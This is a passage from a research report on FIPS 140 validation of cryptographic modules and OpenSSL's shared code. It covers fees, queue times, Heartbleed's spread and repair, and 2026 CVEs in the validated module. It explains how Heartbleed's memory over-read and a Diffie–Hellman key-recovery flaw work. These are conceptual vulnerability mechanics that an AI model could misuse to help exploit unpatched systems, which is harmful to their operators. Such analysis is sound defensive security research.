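NIST's fee is the only part of the validation cost with a public price. Since 2019, NIST has doubled its fee for a full level 1 submission but raised its fee for a rebranding by only a quarter.

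| Submission | NIST fee from October 2019 | NIST fee in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full submission, level 1 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Update with moderate security changes | $4,000 | $5,500 |
| Repair of a publicly listed flaw (CVE) | None | $2,500 |
| Rebrand | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Possible surcharge for a long review, full submission at level 1 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

In 2019 a full submission therefore cost four times as much as a rebranding, and it now costs more than six times as much. If the vendor also needs a new certificate for its entropy source, NIST charges another $5,500, which brings the fees for a new level 1 module to $21,500.

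Repairs are cheap by comparison, but NIST charges for each certificate. In the earlier example of a module with 20 rebranded copies, one flaw would require 21 submissions and $52,500 in fees.

The laboratory and any consultants usually cost much more than this, though they rarely publish prices. In an ABI Research analyst's note, *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, Menting (2025) estimated the total cost of validating a hardware security module at more than $200,000, including NIST's fees. Vendors normally seek level 3 or 4 for these devices, which need physical testing, so validating a level 1 software library should cost less. NIST's fees would be under 10% of Menting's figure.

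No comparable independent estimate exists for level 1 software. The $30,000 package price and the third of a million dollars both came from Marquess, who was selling the first and seeking money for the second, and both figures are more than ten years old. The package reused code that a laboratory had already tested, whereas the larger sum was for a new module whose code nobody had written. The gap between them still shows roughly how much a vendor could save by reusing tested code.

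A vendor must also pay its own engineers to prepare documents and support the laboratory, and they cannot change the module's code while it is under review. In his presentation *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, Lawlor (2025), the head of a testing business, advised vendors to use the smallest module boundary they could and to consider rebranding OpenSSL's module. He called this taking "the well worn path". Laboratories also earn money from rebrandings, so he had a financial interest in this advice, but it shows what vendors hear when they ask how to keep the cost down.

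### How long vendors wait

The programme's waiting times have varied too much to summarise in one figure. The FIPS Lab (2014), a testing laboratory's blog, reported that the wait between submitting a report and receiving the CMVP's comments was eight to nine months in 2013 and three to four months in 2014. It predicted that the improvement would last.

The CMVP began accepting modules under FIPS 140-3 in 2022, but only 19 had finished validation by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. The CMVP then introduced interim validations, citing "the issues caused by the queue length". OpenSSL started the validation of its 3.1.2 module in 2022 and received the certificate in March 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025).

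In October 2025 Lawlor estimated two to three months of testing followed by 13 to 15 months in the queue. He also estimated that about 15 people were working on the programme, which had 236 modules in process.

Dated records of individual modules match his account fairly well. sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module* shows that an Intel module entered the queue by 7 June 2025 and reached finalization on 14 May 2026, at least 341 days later. For 250 of those days, it was waiting for a CMVP reviewer to start reading the report. The Amazon module that took 377 days spent 329 of them waiting for a reviewer.

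OpenSSL's newest module took slightly longer, about 13 months from submission to certificate. OpenSSL (2025) announced the submission of version 3.5.4 in October 2025, and a project page dated September 2026 still listed it as under review. The certificate followed in November 2026 and names version 3.5.9.

The queue has since become much shorter. On 30 November 2026 NIST had 181 modules in process, and 13 of the 172 it listed by name were still waiting for review. Nine of these had joined the queue since 28 October. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had been there since 2025, but a module can't move forward until its laboratory has paid NIST, so the CMVP may not have caused the delay. SafeLogic's experience also suggests a shorter queue. Archer (2026) wrote in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that the company had submitted a new module on 19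 May 2026 and expected a certificate before the end of the year. By 18 November the module had reached comment resolution.

Vendors also have to plan for waits they can't predict. Marquess called validation "a crapshoot" in 2015 after two nearly identical submissions took different lengths of time. One client had submitted the same module more than once to improve its chances, and he said this had worked. NIST (2026) acknowledges that reviews have struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the pace of software releases.

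A long wait for validation gives companies a reason to share a module even when the fees are low. A company that starts its own validation may miss a contract due next spring, but it can use an already validated module immediately.

### How many modules share OpenSSL's code

It is hard to confirm the report, passed on by Wheeler, that most validations in 2013 derived from OpenSSL. In a conference talk after the 2016 sponsorship announcement, Tim Hudson, who co-wrote SSLeay, and Mark Minnoch of SafeLogic said that more than 244 validated products obviously used OpenSSL inside their boundaries. Marquess had put the total number of validations at over 2,400 in 2015, so the obvious cases were about a tenth of the total. The true share must be higher, because a vendor can use the code without making it obvious, but these figures are far from showing a majority.

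Software doesn't easily find the hidden cases. The sec-certs site searches certificate documents for references to other certificates, and it links OpenSSL's certificate, #1747, to old devices that include a privacy card and several link encryptors. Those devices' certificate numbers, from 78 to 105, match numbers that OpenSSL's document gives to its platforms, so the program apparently read platform numbers as certificate numbers. The site carries a warning that such links can be wrong.

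The CMVP's queue offers a more current view. The table counts entries from 30 November 2026 by the library that their names suggest.

| Code named or suggested | Entries in the queue |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel cryptography | About 12 |
| OpenSSL | 8 |
| BoringCrypto (Google) | 4 |
| corecrypto (Apple) | 4 |
| Bouncy Castle | 3 |
| GnuTLS | 3 |
| AWS-LC (Amazon) | 2 |
| Libgcrypt | 2 |
| Security Builder (BlackBerry) | 2 |
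| BSAFE (Dell) | 1 |
| wolfCrypt | 1 |

The eight OpenSSL entries come from six vendors. Canonical submitted three for its Ubuntu system, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Oracle, SAP, Thales and Wind River submitted one each.

These modules share more code than their names indicate. BoringCrypto and AWS-LC both descend from OpenSSL, and counting them raises the total to 14, or about 8% of the listed entries. SafeLogic's new module has no "OpenSSL" in its name, but Archer describes it as OpenSSL-compatible. KeyPair and Hikvision call their modules "FIPS Provider", OpenSSL 3's term for its own module. Dozens of other entries are routers, firewalls and storage devices, and their names don't show which libraries are in their firmware.

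The table is also a limited measure of risk, because the queue includes only recent submissions and a module on millions of phones counts the same as one in a specialised radio. About a dozen entries, submitted by companies including Amazon, Red Hat, HP and SAP, appear to contain the Linux kernel's cryptographic code, so OpenSSL is not the only shared base.

### Whether cost was the reason

The evidence that cost encouraged sharing is strongest for small vendors and newcomers to the government market. SafeLogic wrote in 2016 that the communal OpenSSL certificate let start-ups try selling to federal agencies before investing in their own validation. SafeLogic sells to such companies, but its account is plausible because a start-up could use certificate #1747 for free, while seeking its own validation meant spending tens of thousands of dollars and waiting months with no guarantee of success.

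Large companies had more choice, and many chose to validate modules based on their own libraries. Apple, Dell and BlackBerry all had such modules in the November queue. The cost of validation evidently didn't make them give up their own code. But SafeLogic says that many major corporations relied on OpenSSL's modules, so size alone doesn't predict which option a company will choose.

The order of events is also evidence against the claim that certification made OpenSSL popular. The medical supply programme, DARPA and Opengear all had OpenSSL in their software before they paid to validate it. The library was free, and Higaki noted in 2013 that other widely used programs relied on it, including OpenVPN, OpenSSH and the Apache Tomcat web server. Developers who installed those programs got OpenSSL with them, even if they had never heard of FIPS 140.

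Popularity and certification could still have reinforced each other. Sponsors paid to validate OpenSSL because they already used it, and the free certificate then gave other vendors a reason to choose or keep it. Reznik expected this to continue. When he proposed that vendors work together on compliance, one benefit he listed was that OpenSSL would "foster its dominance among libraries". None of these records shows how many vendors would have picked another library if OpenSSL had never had a certificate.

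## Internet scans: how Heartbleed worked and whom it reached

Many of OpenSSL's users can't be identified from the CMVP's list of certificates, but in April 2014 researchers could count them by scanning the internet. A server with the Heartbleed bug replied to a malformed test message that an unaffected server would ignore, so anyone could find vulnerable machines by sending that message to millions of addresses. The scans are good evidence of how widespread the bug was and how quickly operators fixed it, but much weaker evidence of whether certification had anything to do with either.

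### One message and its reply

Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL's code for the TLS heartbeat, an optional feature that lets either side of a connection check that the other is still there. One side sends a short message and the other sends its content back. The message consists of one byte for its type, two bytes that state the length of the content, the content itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding.

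Suppose a client sends the letter "A", which takes up one byte, and gives the length as 1. The server copies one byte into its reply and returns "A". An attacker sends the same letter but gives the length as 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), describe what a vulnerable server does next:

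1. It reserves about 64 KB of memory for the reply, because that is the declared length.
2. It starts copying at the "A" and doesn't stop until it has copied 65,535 bytes. Only the first byte is the attacker's content, and the rest is whatever lies next to it in the server's memory.
3. It sends the whole block to the attacker.

The attacker couldn't choose which part of the memory to read, but could repeat the request and get another piece each time. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, reported in *OpenSSL TLS heartbeat extension read overflow discloses sensitive information* (2014) that these pieces could include secret keys, user names, passwords and private data the service was handling. The attacker didn't need an account, because the server replied to heartbeats even while the two sides were setting up the connection. OpenSSL kept no log of heartbeat messages,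 so a victim's own records showed nothing unusual. A malicious server could also use the bug to read the memory of a client that connected to it.

OpenSSL's encryption worked correctly, but the heartbeat code lacked a bounds check, a test of whether the declared length fits inside the message that arrived. *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014), committed to OpenSSL on 5 April, fixed this by making the server discard any heartbeat that fails the test.

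### From the first release to the disclosure

OpenSSL's developers added the heartbeat code on 31 December 2011 and released it in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. Anyone could read the code, but no one reported the bug for two years.

*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) reconstructs how news of the bug spread. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the bug on 21 March 2014, and Google repaired its servers the same day. CloudFlare, a web infrastructure company, learned of the bug and repaired its servers on 31 March, a day before Google told the OpenSSL team. On 2 April the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found the bug independently. It told Finland's national cyber security centre, and on 5 April it bought the domain heartbleed.com.

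The OpenSSL team decided to publish the fix once it knew that two groups had found the bug, and it released version 1.0.1g at 17:49 UTC on 7 April. About three hours later, it published an advisory (OpenSSL, 2014) recommending that anyone who couldn't upgrade recompile OpenSSL without heartbeats. Operators could not turn the feature off in a settings file.

OpenSSL's users got very different amounts of warning before Heartbleed became public. Google had 17 days. Red Hat, Debian and a few other operating system makers had less than one day, while Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none. Durumeric and colleagues think the hasty disclosure delayed repairs. So many organisations used OpenSSL that its developers could hardly have warned them all without the news leaking.

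Durumeric and colleagues examined stored network traffic from three research institutions and a decoy server. The first attempt they found to exploit the bug came 21 and a half hours after the disclosure. The lack of earlier attempts is good evidence against widespread attacks during the recorded periods, but an attacker with a few chosen targets could have avoided those four networks. Some later attacks succeeded, including one in which a college student took 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency in six hours, according to SafeLogic's Paley (2014) in *The Upside of the Heartbleed Bug*.

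### How many websites were vulnerable

A researcher named Al-Bassam tested the 10,000 most popular websites 22 hours after the disclosure. Of the 4,317 that supported HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, 630 (about 15%) were vulnerable. Many operators had already repaired their servers by then, so the original share must have been higher.

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning the next day. They tested the Alexa Top 1 Million, a ranking of popular websites, and random samples of 1% of public IPv4 addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. The samples covered obscure servers, office printers and other equipment that a website ranking would leave out.

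The researchers tested servers for Heartbleed without stealing any data. They sent a heartbeat with no content, no padding and a declared length of zero, which the recipient must discard under the TLS rules. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL instead sent back a reply that contained only random padding.

The scanner had a bug that recorded a server as safe when its test timed out. By comparing full scans from 24 April and 1 May, the researchers estimated that the scanner missed 6.5% to 10.5% of vulnerable servers. The errors were spread evenly across the internet, so they made the counts slightly too low without hiding any particular kind of server.

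In the first scan, after two days of urgent repairs, 11% of the HTTPS sites in the Alexa ranking and 5.9% of the HTTPS servers in the random sample were vulnerable. The second figure implies about two million vulnerable machines. No one had measured the vulnerable share before the disclosure, so the researchers worked out upper and lower limits on it for popular sites.

Heartbeats were supported by 60% of HTTPS sites, and about 91% of those sites ran web server software known to be affected, such as Apache or nginx. Assuming all of these were initially vulnerable gives an upper limit of 0.60 × 0.91, or about 55% of HTTPS sites.

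The researchers based the lower limit on the fact that OpenSSL added heartbeats, TLS 1.1 and TLS 1.2 in the same release. A site that ran Apache and supported TLS 1.2 was therefore probably running OpenSSL 1.0.1. In a survey from before the disclosure, 32.6% of HTTPS sites supported TLS 1.1 or 1.2, and 72.7% of those ran affected web server software. Multiplying the two gives about 24%. A few of these sites may have been safe because their operators had compiled OpenSSL without heartbeats, but hardly anyone had a reason to do that before April 2014.

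Between 24% and 55% of popular HTTPS sites were therefore vulnerable at the start. People often quote 66%, which comes from *The Heartbleed Bug*, the question-and-answer page that Codenomicon put on heartbleed.com. The page gives that figure as the combined market share of Apache and nginx, and doesn't claim that all those sites were vulnerable. Many ran an older version of OpenSSL, and others used separate equipment to handle TLS. More than half of the Alexa sites did not support HTTPS.

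Zhang and colleagues used another method and concluded that about 29% of the TLS certificates for popular sites had been on a vulnerable machine. TLS certificates are signed files that let a browser check a website's identity, and they are unrelated to FIPS certificates. Three weeks after the disclosure, the researchers looked for servers that still supported heartbeats and showed other signs of running OpenSSL, because such servers had probably been vulnerable even if they were now safe. They tested the method on 8,651 servers that the Michigan scan had found vulnerable, and it identified 98% of them. The 29% figure counts certificates rather than sites, but it suggests that the true share of vulnerable sites was nearer 24% than 55%.

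Zhang and colleagues also cite an estimate by the internet research firm Netcraft that 17% of all HTTPS sites were vulnerable. This estimate includes the many sites that never appear in a popularity ranking. The rate was highest among the most popular sites, with at least 44 of the top 100 vulnerable.

### The same bug in other products

Heartbleed also affected equipment that few people would expect to use OpenSSL. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 distinct sets of vulnerable devices and software packages, including printers, firewalls, network storage, security cameras, video conferencing systems and a point-of-sale system for pizza restaurants. They recognised products by details in their TLS certificates and counted only clear matches, so the real number was higher.

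Services other than websites were vulnerable too. Three days after the disclosure, 7.5% of mail servers that supported TLS still had the bug, and so did 48% of the relays in Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

Ten networks, most belonging to web hosting or cloud companies, contained 57% of the vulnerable HTTPS servers but under 9% of all HTTPS servers. The exception was Comcast, a home internet provider, where the vulnerable machines were devices from one firewall maker, Fortinet.

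These results support the claim that sharing code concentrates risk. A pizza shop's till and a Tor relay have almost nothing in common except the OpenSSL library, and the same malformed message worked on both. But the scans collected no information about FIPS 140 certificates, and the shared code would have concentrated risk in the same way if FIPS 140 had never existed.

### How quickly operators repaired their systems

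Large websites acted fast. All but five of the top 100 were safe within 22 hours, and all of the top 500 were safe within 48 hours.

Progress then slowed. Among HTTPS sites in the Alexa ranking, the vulnerable share fell from 11.5% on 9 April to 3.1% on 4 June, with most of the improvement in the first two weeks. Across all HTTPS servers, it fell from 6.0% to 1.9%. Much of that drop, from 4.6% to 2.6%, came between 22 and 23 April, when a handful of hosting companies repaired many machines. Concentration had spread the bug widely, but it also let a few companies remove a large part of it.

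Embedded devices, such as printers and firewalls, were harder to repair. They made up 56% of the vulnerable machines in the scan of 24 April, and Durumeric and colleagues thought the owners of many of them had no way to install a fix at the time. Those owners had to wait for the manufacturer, as do customers whose product contains a flawed FIPS module.

After installing the new version, operators also had to generate a new private key, get a new TLS certificate for it, and revoke the old certificate so that browsers would stop accepting it. An attacker might already have copied the old key and could otherwise use it to impersonate the site even after the update.

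Durumeric and colleagues tracked the popular sites that were still vulnerable on 9 April. Within a month, operators had patched 73% of the vulnerable servers but had replaced the certificates on only 10.1% of the sites. Of the sites that replaced them, 14% kept the same private key, so the new certificate gave no protection against anyone who had already stolen that key.

The 10.1% figure does not measure the response of all affected sites, because it leaves out operators who completed every step in the first two days. Zhang and colleagues included those operators and found a better, though still poor, response. By 30 April, operators had replaced 26.7% of the 107,712 certificates whose keys the bug might have exposed, but more than 87% of these certificates had still not been revoked. Only 4.1% of the replacements made because of Heartbleed reused the old key. Revocations also dropped every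 weekend, even in the first weeks of the emergency, which suggests that they depended on staff being at work.

The bug also strained the companies that issue TLS certificates, because so many customers needed help at once. These companies revoked about as many certificates in the three months after the disclosure as in the three years before it. Browsers have to download the lists of revoked certificates, and CloudFlare estimated that revoking all its customers' certificates would add about $400,000 a month in network costs. A shared flaw can therefore overload the services people need to recover from it.

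### Emails that sped up the repairs

Three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether a direct warning would help. They collected contact addresses for the networks that still had vulnerable servers, leaving out embedded devices, and randomly split the contacts into two groups. The first group received an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to recovery advice, and the second received the same kind of email on 7 May.

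After eight days, just before the second group's emails went out, 39.5% of the first group had begun repairs, compared with 26.8% of the second, a relative increase of 47%. Contacts were assigned to the groups at random, so the emails almost certainly caused the difference. However, a contact counted as having begun repairs even if only one of its listed machines was safe.

All 17 recipients who answered a short survey already knew about Heartbleed and had taken some action. The most common explanations for machines that were still vulnerable were that the organisation did not control them directly or that its own scans had missed them. Seventeen volunteers are too few to represent thousands of operators, but their answers are consistent with the problem that customers often can't see which library a product contains. The email solved that problem for them by listing the addresses of the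 vulnerable machines.

### Who was spared

Microsoft's web server, IIS, did not use OpenSSL, and its low share of vulnerable sites helps to show that OpenSSL caused the exposure. IIS ran about 10% of the sites in the Alexa ranking but accounted for only 0.4% of the vulnerable ones. Those 195 sites were exposed because other equipment containing the bug handled TLS in front of the Microsoft server.

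Other TLS libraries, including GnuTLS, NSS, Bouncy Castle and PolarSSL, were also safe. Most of them had no heartbeat code that could contain the bug, so their safety was not entirely due to more careful programming. Zhang and colleagues found that only three common libraries, OpenSSL, GnuTLS and Botan, had ever supported heartbeats. GnuTLS handled the malformed message correctly and left the feature off by default.

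Websites had little need for heartbeats. The feature was meant mainly for DTLS, a variant of TLS for connections that have no other way to tell whether the other side is still there. Ordinary web connections already have a way to do this. Durumeric and colleagues blame the disaster on OpenSSL's decision to include the feature and turn it on by default. On this account, Heartbleed spread so far because a widely shared library had an unnecessary feature enabled, and certification played no part.

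OpenSSL and NSS, the library that the Firefox browser uses, both had FIPS 140 certification, as a cryptographer noted in the title of a blog post, *OpenSSL and NSS are FIPS 140 certified. Is the Internet safe now?* Only OpenSSL had Heartbleed, which makes NSS especially useful for testing the popular account.

Older versions of OpenSSL were also safe, because the 0.9.8 and 1.0.0 series had no heartbeat code. Axway's *Validation Authority is Not Vulnerable to Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160)* gives this as the reason one of the company's security products was not affected. Debian's previous release was also safe, though its current one was vulnerable. Operators who had kept up to date were often worse off, because many had moved to version 1.0.1 for TLS 1.2, which security experts recommended after attacks on older versions of the protocol.

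### What the FIPS module did and did not protect

The bug was in libssl, outside the boundary of OpenSSL's validated module. The OpenSSL Software Foundation's *OpenSSL FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2012) defines that boundary as a single file of compiled code. This code communicates only with the program that calls it, so it never receives a heartbeat message. Two days after the disclosure, Minnoch's *OpenSSL Heartbleed Bug and FIPS* (2014) quoted Marquess as saying that the module was "completely unaffected". Minnoch then worked for the laboratory that had tested the module, and Marquess's company held the certificate, so both had reasons to defend it. Henson made the repair in the folder that holds the TLS code, which confirms what they said.

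NIST's records are consistent with this. The history in *Certificate #1747* has no entry between 20 December 2013 and 27 June 2014. Heartbleed did not require the foundation to change the module.

A server could leak its keys even though the FIPS module it used was unaffected and worked correctly. *The Heartbleed Bug* warns that FIPS mode "has no effect on the vulnerable heartbeat functionality". Some of Minnoch's readers thought that this contradicted Marquess, but both statements are true.

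According to the security policy, the module does not keep a website's private key. The calling program stores the key in its own memory and passes it to the module whenever it needs a signature. The policy depends on the operating system to stop other programs from reading that memory. Heartbleed got around this protection because libssl ran inside the program that held the key, so the server was sending out its own memory.

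Vendors of rebranded modules had to explain the same distinction to their customers. Potter (2014), the founder of SafeLogic, wrote the day after the disclosure that there was "no FIPS impact" but "a security impact". He told customers to assume that an attacker already had their keys, whichever cryptographic module they used.

Keys stored in separate hardware were better protected. Entrust (2014), a company that issues TLS certificates, said its signing keys never left a level 3 hardware module and were never exposed to a server that used OpenSSL. A website could have protected its own private key this way, but the passwords and messages in the server's memory would still have been at risk.

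### Which OpenSSL versions each module required

Validation could still have affected who was vulnerable, because each FIPS module worked only with certain versions of OpenSSL. The table shows four validated modules that were in use in the period before Heartbleed.

| Validated module | OpenSSL version | TLS code inside the boundary? | Had the Heartbleed bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL's module 1.2 | 0.9.8j and later 0.9.8 releases | No | No |
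| OpenSSL's module 2.0 (certificate #1747) | 1.0.1, and 1.0.2 once released | No | Yes, before 1.0.1g |
| Red Hat's module 1.1 | 0.9.8e | Yes | No |
| Red Hat's module for Enterprise Linux 6.2 (certificate #1758) | 1.0.0 | Yes | No |

Heartbleed did not affect users of OpenSSL's older FIPS module. In a reply on the project's mailing list, Mraz (2011) discussed a user guide that listed the module as compatible with the 0.9.8 series but not with 1.0.0. SUSE's enterprise Linux also offered FIPS mode with 0.9.8j (Drahtmueller, 2011, *README-FIPS.txt*), and Codenomicon listed that system as not vulnerable.

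The newer validated module, 2.0, had the opposite effect. According to the OpenSSL wiki, it works with OpenSSL versions 1.0.1 and 1.0.2 "and no others". In April 2014, version 1.0.2 existed only as a test release, and it had the bug too. Anyone who combined module 2.0 with an official OpenSSL release was therefore using vulnerable code, unless they had compiled OpenSSL without heartbeats.

An agency that had used the older module since 2010 and switched to the new one in 2013 to get TLS 1.2 would have followed the rules at every step, but moved from a version of OpenSSL without Heartbleed to one with it. This is the most direct link between validation and Heartbleed that the evidence supports. The link is limited because organisations with no FIPS obligation were moving to 1.0.1 at the same time for the same reason.

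Heartbleed lay outside the validated code, but for at least one Red Hat module this was only because the module used an older version of OpenSSL. Red Hat's security policy for its Enterprise Linux 6.2 module put libssl inside the boundary, as it had for module 1.1. Certificate #1758, which sec-certs' *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6.2 OpenSSL Cryptographic Module* dates to July 2012, therefore covered TLS code. That code came from the 1.0.0 series, which did not have the bug. If Red Hat had validated a module with the same boundary and an early 1.0.1 release, the certified code would have contained Heartbleed.

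The rule against changing a validated module would have helped Red Hat's customers avoid Heartbleed. Red Hat told them that the bug first arrived with Enterprise Linux 6.5. Installing the newer package introduced the bug and also lost the validation, so customers who kept the exact version named on certificate #1758 were safe from it. This was luck, since the same rule would have kept customers on a flawed version if the bug had been in the older code.

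### Why the vulnerable sites had OpenSSL

Certification probably doesn't explain why so many ordinary sites ran OpenSSL 1.0.1, as it would have to for claim 3 to hold at the scale of the web. The vulnerable sites included Reddit, Netflix, Tumblr, Pinterest and Imgur, which served the general public and had no obvious need for validated cryptography. About 90% of the vulnerable sites in the first Alexa scan ran Apache or nginx, and administrators who installed either program usually got OpenSSL with it.

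Certification might still have influenced the operating system makers who supplied OpenSSL to those administrators. A scan cannot test this, because a server sends the same reply whether its owner wanted certified software or accepted the default. The test message also never reaches the FIPS module, so the counts do not distinguish servers that used one from those that did not.

A scan that compared federal agencies' websites with similar sites outside government would have come closer to an answer. Even then, agencies that had stayed on the older FIPS module would have looked safer than average only because the certificate had kept them on old software.

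## Vulnerability records and incident reports: flaws in validated code

Heartbleed was outside the validated module, but validated modules have had flaws too. The best record for OpenSSL is the project's table of every CVE it has issued since it released its first FIPS module for OpenSSL 3.0. The developers note whether each CVE affects the module.

### About one flaw in ten

The table had 99 entries on 10 September 2026. OpenSSL marks nine as affecting a FIPS module. It marks one more as "maybe", because a program would rarely run into the fault inside the boundary.

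OpenSSL has published at least 28 more flaws since that copy. The September release fixed 14, of which 12 were new to the table, according to the CVE numbers listed by 面 (2026) in *OpenSSLの脆弱性*, a Japanese security blog. OpenSSL published another 16 in November. The project's own descriptions, reprinted in stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library*, place all 14 September flaws and at least five of the November ones outside the module. The share of flaws that affect a module is therefore between 7% (9 of 127), if none of the other 11 November flaws does, and 16% (20 of 127), if all of them do.

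A "no" in the table can still mean that the module's code was flawed. OpenSSL gives that answer for one flaw on x86 processors and another on MIPS processors because the validation did not include those platforms, and for a third because it first appeared in a version that nobody had validated. Operators may run a level 1 module on unlisted platforms, so a platform-specific flaw could reach a compliant system without adding to the count of "yes" entries. Conversely, one of the nine "yes" entries, CVE-2026-28386, affects only the module from OpenSSL 3.6, which none of the project's own certificates covers.

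### Two flaws inside the boundary

CVE-2026-31790 can send leftover memory to a stranger, as Heartbleed did on a larger scale. It affects a method for agreeing on a secret key, in which one side encrypts a random secret with the other side's public RSA key and sends the result. OpenSSL's encryption routine returns the number of bytes it has written, or −1 if it fails. The code that called this routine checked only that the returned value was not zero, so it treated a failure as a success, and the application could then send a block of memory that the routine had never filled (OpenSSL, 2026). An attacker could cause the failure by supplying an invalid public key.

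The flaw was in the FIPS modules of OpenSSL 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6. Known-answer tests would not normally reveal it, because they use valid keys, which the routine handles correctly. Simo Sorce of Red Hat reported it in February 2026.

BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026) explains that Google's version of OpenSSL did not have this flaw because OpenSSL's developers introduced it after Google had split off its own copy. The estimate of 14 related modules in the CMVP's queue counted BoringCrypto with OpenSSL, so it overstates how many modules one new flaw would affect.

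CVE-2026-42770 is a mathematical mistake in how OpenSSL checked public numbers in a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In this exchange, each side combines its own private number with the other side's public number to reach a shared secret, using remainders after division by a large prime, p. Valid public numbers belong to a group of q members, where q is also very large. A number Y belongs to the group only if Y^q leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. OpenSSL checked this, but it took q from the other side's key instead of from its own.

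An attacker could therefore claim that q was some small number r, and send a Y whose powers have only r different remainders. The shared secret is Y^x, where x is the victim's private number, so it has only r possible values. The attacker can try them all, see which one the victim is using, and learn the remainder when x is divided by r. If x were 4, an attempt with r = 2 would give a remainder of 0 and one with r = 3 would give 1. The only number from 0 to 5 that fits both is 4. Real private numbers are far larger, but OpenSSL (2026) says a small number of exchanges is enough to recover one.

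OpenSSL rated this flaw low severity because few systems use this type of key with a long-lived private number. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it in April 2026, and the fix came out in June.

### Workarounds in place of repairs

Users of the validated module could not install these fixes without losing validation. For most of 2026, 3.1.2 was the only version with one of the project's own FIPS 140-3 certificates. That certificate is still active, and NIST's *Certificate #4985* gives its end date as 10 March 2030. OpenSSL stopped supporting the rest of the 3.1 library on 14 March 2025, three days after it announced the certificate.

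By the version numbers in the table, four of the nine flaws are definitely in module 3.1.2. The developers no longer analyse the 3.1 series, but CVE-2026-42770 is almost certainly in the module too, since it affects the modules in both 3.0 and 3.4. The project supports a validated module until its certificate ends, and for these five flaws it offers instructions for avoiding the faulty code.

| Flaw in module 3.1.2 | What can go wrong | Workaround |
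|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42770 | A stranger recovers a private key | Compare the two keys' parameters before the exchange |
| CVE-2026-31790 | A stranger receives leftover memory | Check the stranger's public key before using it |
| CVE-2024-13176 | The time taken to sign reveals information about the key | Avoid ECDSA signatures where an attacker can run programs in the same data centre |
| CVE-2024-4603 and CVE-2023-6237 | Checking a very large key takes a long time | Measure the key first and reject it if it is too large |

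These workarounds can be hard to apply. One of the two functions OpenSSL recommends for checking a public key against CVE-2026-31790 is the slow function from the last row, so a programmer who uses it has to apply both workarounds in the right order. The advice on signatures is even harder to follow, because a company that rents cloud servers usually cannot know who else is running programs in the same data center. Its only safe option may be to stop using a popular type of signature. All of these changes have to be made in the application, which many customers cannot modify.

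The same question came up with the first OpenSSL 3.0 certificate. It named version 3.0.0 when the current release was already 3.0.7, and a user, Tom.III, asked on the project's mailing list whether the old module was suitable for use with the new library. Version 3.0.8 repaired two of the nine flaws and 3.0.9 repaired a third, and the certificate later moved to those two versions. Later releases repaired five more, but the certificate did not cover them. Progress through the queue was slow, and sec-certs found an "OpenSSL FIPS Provider" on the CMVP's list for at least 1,094 days from September 2021, though this total seems to combine more than one submission.

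The certificate of November 2026 finally gave users a validated module without either of the 2026 flaws described above. The version OpenSSL first submitted contained both, so the fixes were added during the review.

### Why so few flaws affect the module

The module's share of the flaws is low largely because the module is small. In 2013 it was about one-sixth the size of the full library. If flaws were spread evenly through the code, a module of that size would have had 16 or 17 of the 99, rather than the nine or ten it had. That suggests its code is somewhat better, but the 2013 size figure describes an older module, and OpenSSL has since added a lot of code outside the boundary. That code includes QUIC, a newer protocol for web connections, which accounts for many of the flaws in the 2026 advisories.

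The module also leaves out many algorithms. In August 2026, OpenSSL fixed a mistake that could make two encryption methods accept forged messages. The module was unaffected because NIST had approved neither method. Another flaw let an attacker learn about a signing key from how long signatures took, but only with certain elliptic curves. The curves in the module have their own, more carefully written code. FIPS 140 probably helped, because a short list of approved algorithms leaves fewer places for mistakes.

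The table can include only flaws that somebody found and reported. Researchers tend to look where an attacker can send data directly, which means TLS, QUIC and the code that reads certificates and encrypted email. A mistake in the underlying arithmetic could go unnoticed longer because fewer people are looking for it.

The recent rise in discoveries is a partial check on this. Six of the 44 flaws with CVE numbers from 2021 to 2024 (14%) were in a module, compared with three of the 55 with numbers from 2025 and 2026 (5%). If the module had contained many flaws that only a more thorough search would find, its share should have risen as searches improved.

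### Flaws found by AI

AI systems now find many of OpenSSL's flaws. The release of 27 January 2026 fixed 12, and AISLE, a security company, announced that its AI system had discovered all of them. Schneier (2026) reprinted the company's account in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. Three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, and one predated OpenSSL, which inherited it from SSLeay. They had gone undetected through two decades of audits and millions of hours of fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenSSL accepted the AI system's proposed fixes for five of the 12 flaws.

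Someone outside AISLE also found at least one of the 12 flaws. OpenSSL (2026) credits a researcher called Hamza with finding it independently, about a month after AISLE first reported it. None of the 12 was in the FIPS module.

AISLE then took credit for five of the seven flaws in the April release. It describes three of the five as "simultaneously reported" by others, but OpenSSL's dates show that others reported two of those three first. One outside firm reported CVE-2026-28389 more than six weeks before AISLE did, and two other parties reported CVE-2026-28390 a few days before it did. AISLE was first to report three of the seven, one of which was in the FIPS module from version 3.6. AISLE presents the results as evidence that its product beats larger models, so it has a reason to overstate its count.

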